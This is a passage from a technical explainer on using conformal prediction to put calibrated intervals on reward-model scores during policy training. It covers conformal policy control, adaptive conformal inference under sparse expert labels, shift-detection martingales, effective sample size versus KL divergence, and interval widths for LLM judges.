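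In the refund example, where training raises credits from 10% to 50% of settlements, let the bound fail as often as the earlier intervals did, on 5% of refunds and 55% of credits. Suppose the calibration set contains 45 refunds with 2 failures and 5 credits with 3 failures. As β rises, the results are:

| β | Credits under the clipped policy | Estimated miss rate, with worst case | True miss rate |
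|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 10% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| 1.00 | 17% | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| 1.39 | 22% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| 2.00 | 29% | 24.6% | 19.3% |
| 5.00 | 50% | 38.4% | 30.0% |

With a limit of 20%, the method stops at β = 1.39, and the agent gives credits in 22% of episodes. A β of 2 would also have met the limit, but 50 labels are too few to show this. With a limit of 10%, even the reference policy fails the test, because the imaginary output raises its estimate to 11.8%. The developer would then keep the reference policy.

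Deploying the clipped policy requires no further training. The developer draws an output from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability β divided by its policy ratio (or always, if the ratio is below β), and otherwise draws again. At β = 1.39, this accepts every refund and 28% of credits. When β is small, drawing from the reference policy and accepting in proportion to the ratio rejects fewer draws. Either method works well for a single reply, because the agent can discard it before sending. Both are harder to use for a whole conversation, because the agent can't take back messages that the customer has already answered.

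### The guarantee and its stability term

The theorem states that the average loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β depends on individual calibration examples. It is the average relative change in β when one example replaces another.

The proof compares the method with an ideal version that is given the new output's loss. The ideal version keeps the risk within α, and the real method never uses a larger β than the ideal version, because it assigns the new output the worst possible loss. But a smaller β does not guarantee a smaller risk, since the optimized policy may be safer than the reference policy in some respects. This is why the search starts from the safe end and stops at the first failure. The chosen β also varies with the examples in the calibration set, and ε bounds the effect of that variation.

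The stability term can be large when there are few labels. In the refund example, if one of the three failed credits had met its bound, β would have been 2.16 instead of 1.39, a relative change of 55%. Many other replacements, such as one successful refund for another, would have left β unchanged. If the average change were 10%, the theorem would guarantee a miss rate of at most 28% instead of 20%. For a related method that tunes a threshold instead of a policy, Prinster and colleagues construct a case in which the risk reaches 1.5α, so some condition of this kind is necessary for that method.

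The theorem also assumes that the reference policy's true risk is at most α, that all the policies can produce the same outputs, and that some β passes the test. The last assumption is easy to check. Because of clipping, doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any output. The policy therefore varies smoothly with β, so the loss itself doesn't have to.

Like ordinary coverage, the guaranteed risk is an average over situations and calibration sets. The theorem also assumes that the mix of customer requests stays the same, and Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring it for changes.

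The theorem applies to exact weights. Over several rounds, these weights again involve every possible order of the data, so in practice the researchers treat all past examples as draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample of outputs. If all the calibration data come from one reference policy, the mixture is just that policy and the mixture approximation is exact.

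### Experiments with policy control

The active-learning experiments used data on robot-arm movements, airfoil noise and medical expenditure. A Gaussian process started with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time, favouring those with the most uncertain predictions. The researchers marked some records as infeasible, mostly unusual ones, which this method also tends to choose. Conformal policy control kept the share of infeasible choices at the 20% limit on all three datasets while prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without control, perhaps partly because the researchers had given infeasible records noisier labels.

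A harder test used a language model with 14 million parameters to design 32-token sequences, scored by a synthetic function that imitates protein design. A sequence was infeasible if it contained certain pairs of neighbouring tokens. The model trained for 20 rounds on pairs of better and worse sequences. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. With control, the chosen limit determined how high the share rose, and the scores still improved. Limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because fewer evaluations went to infeasible ones, but few developers of a customer-service agent could accept such a loose limit.

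The researchers also compared conformal policy control with an existing optimizer that learns to avoid infeasible points, on a two-dimensional problem with a 40% limit. The optimizer alone exceeded the limit at all three sampling temperatures they tried. Adding conformal policy control brought the rate well below 40%, with similar or better rewards.

The paper's medical question-answering test covers claim filtering, not policy control. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, and this policy did not change. The method removed claims with low confidence scores so that the average share of false claims among those left stayed within a limit.

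## Can new expert labels correct the intervals during training?

Policy ratios become unstable over long episodes, and they can't be used to detect whether experts have become stricter. If experts keep scoring some of the new policy's episodes, the developer can measure how often the intervals miss the experts' scores and adjust them. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a simple rule for this adjustment in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The rule requires no weights and no assumptions about how the data change.

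### The update rule

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working rate α(t), which sets the rank of the calibration error used for episode t. After an expert labels the episode, the developer computes the next working rate:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t)).

Here miss(t) is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower working rate gives a wider interval. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9γ and a hit raises it by 0.1γ, so nine hits undo one miss.

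With the 50 calibration errors of the refund example and γ = 0.05, two early misses have this effect:

| Episode | Working rate | Half-width of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 46th smallest error | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 49th smallest error | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | Infinite | Hit |
| 4 | 0.015 | Infinite | Hit |
| 5 | 0.020 | Largest error | Hit |

### Why the average miss rate is right

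The proof uses only arithmetic. When the working rate is below 0, the method reports the whole number line, which cannot miss, so the rate rises at the next step. When it is above 1, the method reports an empty interval, which always misses, so the rate falls. A single step is smaller than γ, so the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates and rearranging gives

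average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The average miss rate therefore differs from α by at most (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT). This bound holds for any sequence of episodes and labels, even if the policy trains on the intervals. If α(1) = 0.1, the bound after 500 labels is 0.18 for γ = 0.01 and 0.038 for γ = 0.05.

Most of that allowance is for intervals that are too wide. The average miss rate exceeds α only if the working rate ends below its starting value, α(1), and the working rate can fall by at most α(1) + γ. The same equation then limits the excess over α to 2.2 percentage points for γ = 0.01 and 0.6 points for γ = 0.05. With 50 labels, the limits are 22 and 6 points. Adaptive conformal inference lost coverage in the 70-round active-learning test described earlier. That result need not contradict the theorem, because the limit for 70 labels and γ = 0.01 is 16 points.

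### What a faster rate costs

A larger γ corrects the intervals sooner after a shift but makes their coverage less steady when nothing has changed. Suppose a policy update makes the true miss rate three times the working rate, so it jumps from 10% to 30%. Each new label then multiplies the excess over 10% by 1 − 3γ on average. If there is no shift and the true miss rate equals the working rate, coverage still varies from episode to episode, with a standard deviation of about √(0.045γ).

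| γ | Labels needed to cut the excess from 20 points to 2 | Standard deviation of coverage without a shift | Highest possible average miss rate over 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 152 | 1.5 points | 14.2% |
| 0.01 | 76 | 2.1 points | 12.2% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 4.7 points | 10.6% |

Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005 in their experiments. Under a simplified model of drift, they found that the best γ is proportional to the square root of how much the ideal working rate changes per step. A developer does not know the size of that change in advance. Their follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), avoids choosing one value by running several step sizes in parallel and favouring those that have recently performed best.

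The choice of nonconformity score also affects how stable coverage is. When Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of stocks, coverage stayed close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis if they divided each error by the predicted volatility, but swung much more widely if they didn't. Similarly, dividing a reward model's errors by an estimate of its uncertainty could reduce how much the working rate needs to adjust.

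*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) applied the method to hourly scores for 50 AI agents. Each score combined benchmark results, adoption, online sentiment and development activity. After a new release of the coding agent Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over 48 hours. Fixed-width intervals lost coverage. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than ordinary conformal ones.

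This study, a workshop poster at ICML 2026, shows the intended behaviour, but under easy conditions, since new scores arrived every hour without any expert work. The 35% figure comes from a single plotted release. Average coverage can also hide poor coverage for some agents. With a target of 80%, ordinary conformal intervals covered only 64.6% of scores for the 15 most volatile agents. Calibrating those agents separately raised coverage to 80.4% and made their intervals 22% wider. However, the reported averages are not fully consistent. Coverage of 64.6% for the volatile agents and 80% for the other 35 would give about 75% overall, but the reported figure is 80.4%.

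### What the average leaves out

As with conditional coverage, a method can meet the target without using any information about the reward model's errors. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) show in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that average coverage can be exactly right even when every interval is either empty or infinite.

The average can also hide a decline in coverage. If the intervals contain every label in the first half of training and 80% of them in the second half, average coverage is 90%, but the developer deploys a policy from the second half.

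Liang and colleagues therefore measure regret, the sum of the absolute differences between actual and target coverage at every step, so that high coverage early can't offset low coverage later. Their method works in rounds, each three times as long as the last, and sets the half-width for each round from the errors in the previous round. After each label, it also checks for a change. For every recent stretch of m labels within the round, it divides the difference between the actual and expected numbers of hits by √m. If the result exceeds a threshold for any stretch, the method starts again with a short round.

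They prove that if the error distribution changes abruptly N times in T steps, regret grows no faster than √((N+1)T), up to logarithmic factors, and that no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, four policy updates in 500 labels would give an average coverage gap of √(5/500), or 10 percentage points. More updates with the same number of labels would widen the gap. The theorem assumes independent data, which fails when earlier labels influence the policy that produces later episodes.

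In simulations of 10,000 steps, the best step size for adaptive conformal inference depended on the type of drift. Liang and colleagues' method did about as well as the best step size chosen in hindsight, but the simulations provided a label at every step. With their detection threshold of 4, detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30% takes roughly 400 labels in the same round, because 0.2 × √400 = 4. The threshold in their theorem is at least 28, which a developer with 500 labels could not reach even if every interval missed.

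### When experts label a random fraction

Experts can read only a small share of the episodes. Suppose a random draw selects each episode for them to read with probability p, and the developer updates the working rate only after the selected episodes. The proof then applies directly to the labelled episodes. Because the draw is unrelated to whether the interval missed, the same bound holds for the expected miss rate over all episodes, with pT in place of T. For 10,000 refund requests with 5% labelled, the bound is the one for 500 labels. The draw should take place after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't behave differently in the episodes that experts will read.

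The labelling probability can also vary between episodes. Experts might read 20% of disputes and 2% of routine requests. The developer then divides each update by the episode's labelling probability, so a labelled routine request moves the working rate ten times as far as a labelled dispute. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extended online conformal prediction to expert labels that arrive only some of the time. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) notes that the labelling probability may depend on earlier data.

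*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives an explicit bound for a version that adjusts the interval's threshold directly. If each label arrives with probability p and is otherwise lost, the gap between the average risk and α is at most

B/(ηT) + 1/(pT),

where B is the largest possible score and η is the step size in the same units. Take B = 10 points, T = 10,000 episodes, p = 5% and η = 0.01. A miss then widens the interval by 0.18 points on each side, and the bound is 10.2 percentage points. Raising η to 0.1 lowers the bound to 1.2 points, but each miss then adds 1.8 points to the half-width, which doubles the refund example's original interval. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, show that a developer can build prior knowledge into such updates and still keep the long-term coverage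 guarantee.

Delayed labels also weaken the guarantee. If labels arrive in batches of 50, all 50 intervals can miss before the developer makes any correction, and the working rate can fall as low as −50γ. With 500 labels and γ = 0.01, as in the earlier calculation, this delay raises the limit on excess misses from 2.2 to 12 percentage points.

### When experts label chosen episodes

Developers often prefer to have experts read the episodes where the reward model is least certain, because those labels improve the model most. Adaptive conformal inference then controls the miss rate only among those episodes, which leave out the model's confident mistakes. Suppose experts read the 10% of episodes with the highest estimated uncertainty, and the intervals miss the expert's label in 10% of those episodes but would miss it in 40% of the rest. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the rate across all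 episodes is 37%.

If experts read only the episodes with the highest predicted rewards, the guarantee applies only to those episodes. Overestimates there matter most for policy training, but the policy may later produce more episodes of other kinds. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) deliberately takes a similar approach, updating its threshold only after selected cases. A developer who uses such a rule should claim coverage only for the selected group.

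The remedy is to give every episode some known chance of being read and to divide by that chance, as above. Every episode needs some chance because reweighting cannot correct for a type of episode that experts never read. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) applies this kind of labelling under a fixed budget. Its labelling rules produced more useful prediction sets with fewer labels than simple baselines, while keeping a risk guarantee at all times.

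Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a different kind of selection, in which the true label is visible only if the prediction set contains it. For example, a user searching for a document can pick the right one only if it is in the results. They tested adaptive conformal inference, adding calibration scores only when the label was visible. Because the missing scores were the worst ones, the method fell short of its 90% target on all three tasks: image classification, document retrieval and setting auction prices.

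Their own method starts by including every possible label and removes labels only when the data justify it. When the true label is outside the set, the method records the current threshold in place of the unseen score. It also adds a safety margin for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, no set in T steps is smaller than the ideal one. In the experiments, the method's coverage never fell below the required level.

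The safety margin makes this method a poor fit for expert-labelled rewards. At 90% coverage, the margin for a 500-step run is so large that the method could not exclude any label before step 622, so the run would end without a useful interval. The theorem also assumes one fixed distribution, which a changing policy violates. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption for the same kind of feedback.

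*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) reduces the number of labels further. Its method receives a label only when it makes no prediction, and the expected share of such cases in T steps is about T^(−1/3). On two sets of prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for detecting harmful requests, it used about 5% of the labels. But its guarantee requires a data stream fixed in advance. A policy that trains on the intervals changes the stream in response to them, so the guarantee does not apply.

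### A procedure for sparse labels

With a few hundred labels in total, a developer cannot wait for a long-run average to settle. It is more practical to train in rounds and recalibrate in each one. For example, suppose experts can score 150 episodes per round:

1. Freeze the policy and draw 150 of its episodes at random. Before anyone reads them, assign 50 at random to training, 50 to calibration and 50 to auditing.
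2. Retrain the reward model on the new training labels and the labels from earlier rounds, then freeze it.
3. Compute the new model's errors on the 50 calibration episodes and use them to set the interval width.
4. Count how often these intervals miss on the 50 audit episodes.
5. Train the policy on the predicted rewards, weighting the calibration errors by the ratio of the updated policy to the frozen one.
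6. At the start of the next round, move the calibration and audit labels into the training set and draw new episodes.

An even split between training and calibration labels is only a starting point. More training labels improve the predictions, which narrows the intervals, while more calibration labels make coverage steadier. Gibbs and Candès also recommend refitting the model on recent data to narrow the intervals. In Liang and colleagues' simulations with shifting inputs, a model that kept learning gave narrower intervals and steadier coverage than one trained only at the start.

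Step 3 is necessary because the old errors were computed with the old model. The developer can't reuse the old calibration labels for this step if the new model was trained on them. Fresh calibration labels also reset the policy ratio to 1 at the start of each round, so the weights only have to account for one round of training instead of all the training since the first reference policy.

The audit can catch large failures but not small ones. If the developer treats ten or more misses out of 50 as a failure, intervals with a true miss rate of 10% fail the audit about 2% of the time, those with a rate of 20% fail 56% of the time, and those with a rate of 30% fail 96% of the time. A developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes the same audit is using those labels for selection, and needs new labels to check the result.

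Repeated recalibration also increases the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. Each set of 50 labels has a 43% chance of giving true coverage below 90%, so the chance of this happening at least once in five independent rounds is 94%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this for a single calibration set that keeps growing. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the risk stays within the limit at every recalibration. A new policy in each round changes the distribution, so the developer would need to restart that guarantee or account for the shift.

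### Detecting shifts between audits

Between rounds, experts can score a few randomly chosen episodes each day, and a conformal test martingale can use these scores to keep testing whether the data are exchangeable. Each new label gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of errors at least as large as the new one. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test is a series of bets against this, starting with a wealth of 1. A bet on unusually large errors multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p after each label, so a p-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 1.46 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

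If the p-values are uniform, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however often the developer checks the wealth.

After enough policy updates, an ordinary martingale would raise an alarm even when the intervals are still fine. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a weighted version that tests whether a given set of weights explains the change. If the weights are policy ratios, an alarm suggests that the ratios are wrong or that experts now score the same output differently. *WATCH* estimates its weights with a classifier and runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the same inputs are probably now getting different labels.

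In experiments on three datasets with a false-alarm limit of 1%, the weighted martingales needed 116, 190 and 173 labelled examples on average to detect a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. An earlier method that tracks the miss rate directly needed 537, 603 and 803. A calculation for the refund example gives a figure similar to those for the weighted martingales. If errors that used to be in the top 10% now occur 30% of the time, and the test always bets on large errors, its wealth takes about 97 labels to grow from 1 to 100.

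Even this faster test could therefore use most of a round's labels before it detected a serious change. It can also lose wealth during a long period without change and then take longer to react. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) reduces this problem by combining martingales that start at different times.

The weighted test also requires that each new example not depend on the order of the earlier examples, though it may depend on which examples they were. The first versions of *WATCH* omitted this condition. It holds in the paper's covariate-shift setting but can fail if the policy keeps training on new labels while the test runs, because the result of training usually depends on the order of the data. The developer can avoid the problem by keeping the policy fixed during each test and starting a new test after each update.

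## How wide do the intervals become?

A reward interval can have the right coverage and still be too wide to use. Its width comes from variation in the experts' labels, errors in the reward model, and the loss of usable calibration labels when the policy changes.

Suppose that experts' labels on the 0-to-10 refund scale vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the reward model's errors in predicting that average also have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the two errors are independent and normal, the total error has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The narrowest 90% interval is then plus or minus 2.33 points, which covers 47% of the scale. Halving the model's error would narrow the interval to plus or minus 1.84 points, and a perfect model would still leave plus or minus 1.64.

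These figures assume the developer knows the distribution of errors exactly. With only nine equally weighted labels, the half-width is the largest of the nine errors. In this example, the half-width falls between 1.7 and 3.6 points for 80% of calibration sets, so it depends largely on chance.

An infinite interval covers the whole 0-to-10 scale, so it gives no information about the episode. Average widths can hide such intervals. If a fifth of all intervals span the whole scale and the rest are 4.7 points wide, the average is 5.8 points, which looks only moderately worse.

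Policy change can also make the reward model's errors larger. In the earlier example with normal errors, the policy proportional to exp(λf) raises the average overestimate to 1 point at λ = 1 and 2 points at λ = 2. Even with unlimited labels, an interval centred on the prediction must grow from ±1.64 points to ±2.28 at λ = 1 and ±3.28 at λ = 2. If the developer corrects the two ends separately, the interval moves down by the average overestimate and stays 3.3 points wide.

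### Effective labels and KL divergence

The effective sample size is roughly n divided by the average squared policy ratio. To relate this to the KL divergence, suppose that the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed across the reference policy's outputs, with variance s². Because the ratio averages 1, its logarithm must have a mean of −s²/2. Under the new policy, the log ratio has the same variance but a mean of +s²/2, and this mean is the KL divergence. The average squared ratio is exp(s²), or exp(2 × KL), so

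effective sample size ≈ n × exp(−2 × KL).

The assumption holds exactly in the example with normal errors, where the log ratio is λf plus a constant. For other distributions, *Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that the average squared ratio is always at least exp(KL), so for large n the effective sample size cannot exceed n × exp(−KL).

| KL divergence (nats) | Effective size of 500 labels, normal log ratios | Highest possible for any ratios | Infinite 90% intervals with 500 labels | Infinite 90% intervals with 50 labels |
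|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 184 | 303 | under 0.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 68 | 184 | 2% | 31% |
| 2 | 9 | 68 | 16% | 56% |
| 3 | 1 | 25 | 34% | 70% |

The last two columns give the share of the new policy's outputs with infinite intervals, assuming normally distributed log ratios and a total calibration weight equal to its average, n. The total is usually below n when a few huge weights dominate, so the true shares are somewhat higher.

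More labels allow only a little more policy change. Keeping 50 effective labels limits the divergence to 1.15 nats with 500 labels and 2.3 nats with 5,000.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a large effective sample size, because the average squared ratio can exceed exp(KL) by any amount, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes. Suppose the new policy uses a phrase in 1% of episodes, and the reference policy used it in one of 100,000. The divergence is only 0.06 nats. With 500 labels, the formula that assumes normal log ratios gives an effective size of 444, but the average squared ratio is 11, so the actual effective size is about 46. The harm to the intervals is limited, because only the 1% of episodes with the phrase get infinite ones.

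*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, under fairly general conditions, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate an average under a new distribution by reweighting. That is only about seven samples at 2 nats, but the paper's measure of accuracy gives less influence to rare, huge weights than the effective sample size does. Accuracy also improves slowly beyond that threshold. According to *Beyond exponential tilting*, the main term in the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many samples.

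### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection wastes fewer labels at the same KL divergence because its weights cannot exceed N. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that a response that outranks a share F of the reference responses to its prompt has a weight of N × Fᴺ⁻¹. Without ties, F is evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1) and the effective sample size is n(2N − 1)/N². *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives an equivalent result and shows that the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

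| N | KL divergence (nats) | Effective size of 500 labels | Effective size at the same KL with normal log ratios | Labels for a finite 90% interval on the top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 219 | 140 | 36 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 61 | 13 | 144 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 16 | 1 | 576 |

For N = 16, 500 labels thus give an effective sample size of about 60. A candidate ranked above all other possible responses has a weight of 16, which is below the limit of about 56 (500/9), so its interval is finite. With 100 labels, the limit is about 11, and the interval is infinite for that candidate and every other response in the top 2.4% by predicted reward. These responses make up about a third of best-of-16 picks.

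Finite intervals for top candidates are also wider than they would be with unlimited labels. With 500 labels, the half-width is the 92.9th percentile of the weighted calibration errors instead of the 90th. If the weighted errors are normal, the interval is about 10% wider with 500 labels and 34% wider with 200.

Estimating F requires extra responses from the reference policy and their predicted rewards, but no expert labels. The estimate must be precise at high percentiles, where the weight changes fastest. For N = 16, the weight rises from 7.4 at the 95th percentile to 13.8 at the 99th.

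### How far trained language models move

Few papers report KL divergences for whole responses. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reports 6.76 nats between two versions of GPT-2, one of them trained to write positive film reviews. The training used pairs of reviews ranked by a sentiment classifier, not reinforcement learning. At this divergence, 500 labels have an effective size of at most 0.6, whatever the distribution of the ratios. An effective size of nine would require at least 7,800 labels, or 6.7 million if the log ratios are normally distributed.

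Amini and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward and a range of KL penalties. Some of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence were more than 5 nats from the starting model. At 5 nats, 500 labels have an effective sample size of at most 3.4.

For larger models, developers more often report divergence per token. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared 48 fine-tuning settings, most of which produced a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. Beyond 0.3, the model's helpfulness collapsed. Even at 0.02 nats per token, the total divergence is 2 nats for a 100-token reply and 10 nats for a 500-token reply. To keep 50 effective labels out of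 500, the longer reply would need a divergence of about 0.0023 nats per token.

These settings covered fine-tuning on new data, but training on rewards may change fewer tokens. *Sparse but Critical* found that reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic answer checks shifts the model's token probabilities at relatively few positions. If ten tokens in a 500-token reply each shift by 0.2 nats, the total is 2 nats. That is much less than 10 nats, but it is still enough to reduce the effective number of labels from 500 to about nine if the log ratios are normally distributed.

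A KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the divergence of well-tuned models with this penalty grew at first and then rose only slowly. Without the penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters severely overoptimized, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion reached similar divergences without immediately collapsing. The divergence therefore indicates how many labels remain usable, but not how large the reward model's errors have become.

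Small errors in measuring the divergence also have a large effect on the estimated number of usable labels. Amini and colleagues found that a popular estimator averaged 6.28 nats instead of 6.76 and varied far more between repetitions. If log ratios are normally distributed, underestimating the divergence by 0.48 nats makes the effective sample size look 2.6 times as large as it is.

### Widths measured for language-model judges

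Language-model judges often rate other models' outputs in place of human experts. Studies of prediction intervals for these ratings use calibration and test data from the same source, so the interval widths reflect label noise and model error, but not the effect of a policy change.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three judges: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The judges rated 1,600 text summaries, each with an average rating from three people, and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers. The researchers turned the judges' log-probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 into 90% intervals, using half of each dataset for calibration and averaging the results over 30 random splits. The table shows the range across the three judges for R2CCP, a method that models the whole distribution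 of the human rating. Sheng and colleagues considered R2CCP the best compromise between width and coverage. The scale spans four points, so an interval of width 2 covers half of it.

| Rated quality or dataset | Average width as a share of the scale | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency with the source | 15–17% | 90.4–90.9% |
| Summaries: fluency | 22–24% | 89.4–90.2% |
| Summaries: relevance | 49–50% | 89.7–90.5% |
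| Summaries: coherence | 58–66% | 89.5–90.1% |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI | 40–46% | 84.0–87.9% |
| Reasoning: GSM8K | 47–54% | 85.1–86.7% |
| Reasoning: DROP | 57–61% | 84.7–86.4% |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 73–74% | 85.3–87.0% |

Interval width depended much more on what the judge was rating than on which model was the judge. On the reasoning sets, conformalized quantile regression kept coverage at 95% or more, but its intervals spanned 74% to 96% of the rating scale.

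Coverage on the reasoning sets falls several points short of its target over 30 random splits, which suggests that some step in the procedure did not meet the conditions of the conformal guarantee. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the cause is having few calibration examples, but the guarantee holds on average for a calibration set of any size.

Some of the missing coverage was easy to recover because human ratings take only certain values. An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one whole-number rating, 3, and rounding its ends outwards adds 2 and 4. With one method and judge on e-SNLI, adjusting the ends to possible ratings raised coverage from 86% to 96%, while the average width stayed at 48% of the scale.

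*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combined intervals from the same three judges on the same tasks. With R2CCP, the combined intervals spanned 17% of the scale for consistency, 23% for fluency, 50% for relevance and 61% for coherence, with coverage between 89.8% and 90.7%. These widths and coverages are almost exactly the averages of the single-judge figures, so combining the judges did not narrow the intervals. On the reasoning sets, coverage stayed near 86%, even though the method's final recalibration should have raised it to 90%.

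Intervals can be even wider when judges assess answers about images. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, applied R2CCP to a 7-billion-parameter judge on 14 visual tasks, where one person had rated each answer. The intervals averaged 3.05 points, or 76% of the 1-to-5 scale. For image captions with ratings averaged across several people, the same judge and method gave intervals averaging 0.68 points, or 17%. (The paper reports 61% and 14% because it divides by five instead of the scale's four-point range.) Coverage was 90% in both cases. The comparison can't separate label noise from model error, because the caption task was also easier for the judge. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 on captions, compared with 0.40 on the visual tasks.

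A judge with wide intervals may be good at ranking responses. Among the 14 visual tasks, this judge had its highest correlation with human ratings, 0.51, on questions about charts, where its intervals covered 77% of the scale. On another task, its intervals were narrower, covering 60% of the scale, but the correlation was only 0.16. An algorithm that only compares responses to the same prompt may therefore get useful information from a reward model whose intervals are too wide to give a precise absolute score.

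### Ways to narrow the intervals

One way to narrow the intervals is to reduce the noise in the labels. In the example with two errors of 1 point each, averaging three experts' scores for every episode narrows the interval from plus or minus 2.33 to plus or minus 1.90. It also brings the target closer to the average label that policy training aims to raise. But each episode then needs three expert readings, so 150 readings provide only 50 calibration episodes instead of 150. The narrower interval is not worth the lost episodes when policy change has already made most of the labels unusable.

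Better predictions narrow the intervals without this drawback. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) put 90% intervals around language models' overall ratings, which are similar to chess ratings. The intervals narrowed by an average of 56% on each of two datasets when they were built from the judge's graded scores instead of its verdicts on which answer won. For one judge, the median width fell from 580 to 117 rating points, and the intervals covered 107 of 116 models.

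More information or a more flexible method does not always narrow the intervals. When Kumar and colleagues combined the log-probabilities from three judges, the intervals averaged 3.14 points wide, compared with 2.85 for the best judge alone. Conformalized quantile regression, which had clearly narrowed intervals in Romano and colleagues' simulation, produced intervals that spanned 99% of the scale because the judge's log-probabilities predicted the quantiles poorly. Calibrating separately for easy, medium and hard tasks made intervals 17% narrower on the easy tasks and 4% wider on the hard ones.

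If policy change is the main problem, labels on recent policies are far more useful than labels on the original one. In the example with normal errors, suppose the policy moves 2 nats from the reference policy in four equal steps of λ. If experts label 500 episodes before the first step, the effective size at the end is nine. If they instead label 125 episodes before each step, the last batch comes from a policy only 0.125 nats from the final one and has an effective size of 97. Both plans use 500 labels, but the second makes training wait for the experts at every step.

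Checking episodes continuously would take many more labels. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) checked 10% of its training samples against a "gold" reward that stood in for true preferences. With 512 samples per step and 600 steps, that is about 30,700 checks, far more than a developer could ask experts to make.

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes capping large weights, which also narrows the intervals but weakens the guarantee. At 2 nats with normally distributed log ratios, a cap of 10 raises the effective size of 500 labels from 9 to 77 and typically removes all infinite intervals. By Lei and Candès's bound, however, coverage could fall from 90% to as low as 67%. Coverage would fall most if the reward model's errors were largest on the outputs that the new policy favours most.

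The developer can also keep the policy closer to the calibration data and accept less improvement. In the example with normal errors, the average label rises by the square root of the KL divergence. Stopping at 0.5 nats instead of 2 therefore halves the gain from 1.41 to 0.71 points, but it raises the effective sample size of 500 labels from 9 to 184.

A KL penalty during training has a similar effect, but for narrow intervals it should measure distance from the policy whose outputs the experts labelled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that developers most often measure it from the instruction-tuned model, but can also use an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Changing the training algorithm may not improve the trade-off. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), two algorithms achieved very similar predicted rewards at the same divergence on both datasets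 tested.

Stopping earlier may even raise the true reward if the reward model overrates the outputs it scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a softer version of best-of-N, which picks each candidate with a probability that rises with its predicted reward instead of always taking the highest. They altered the predicted rewards so that, among the top 5% of responses, higher predictions went with lower true rewards. From N of about 50, the average true reward was about 10% higher with the softer selection than with ordinary best-of-N. However, they needed true rewards for a sample of responses to find the right degree of softness, which for the refund agent would mean more expert labels.

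## Can the lower end of an interval serve as a pessimistic reward?

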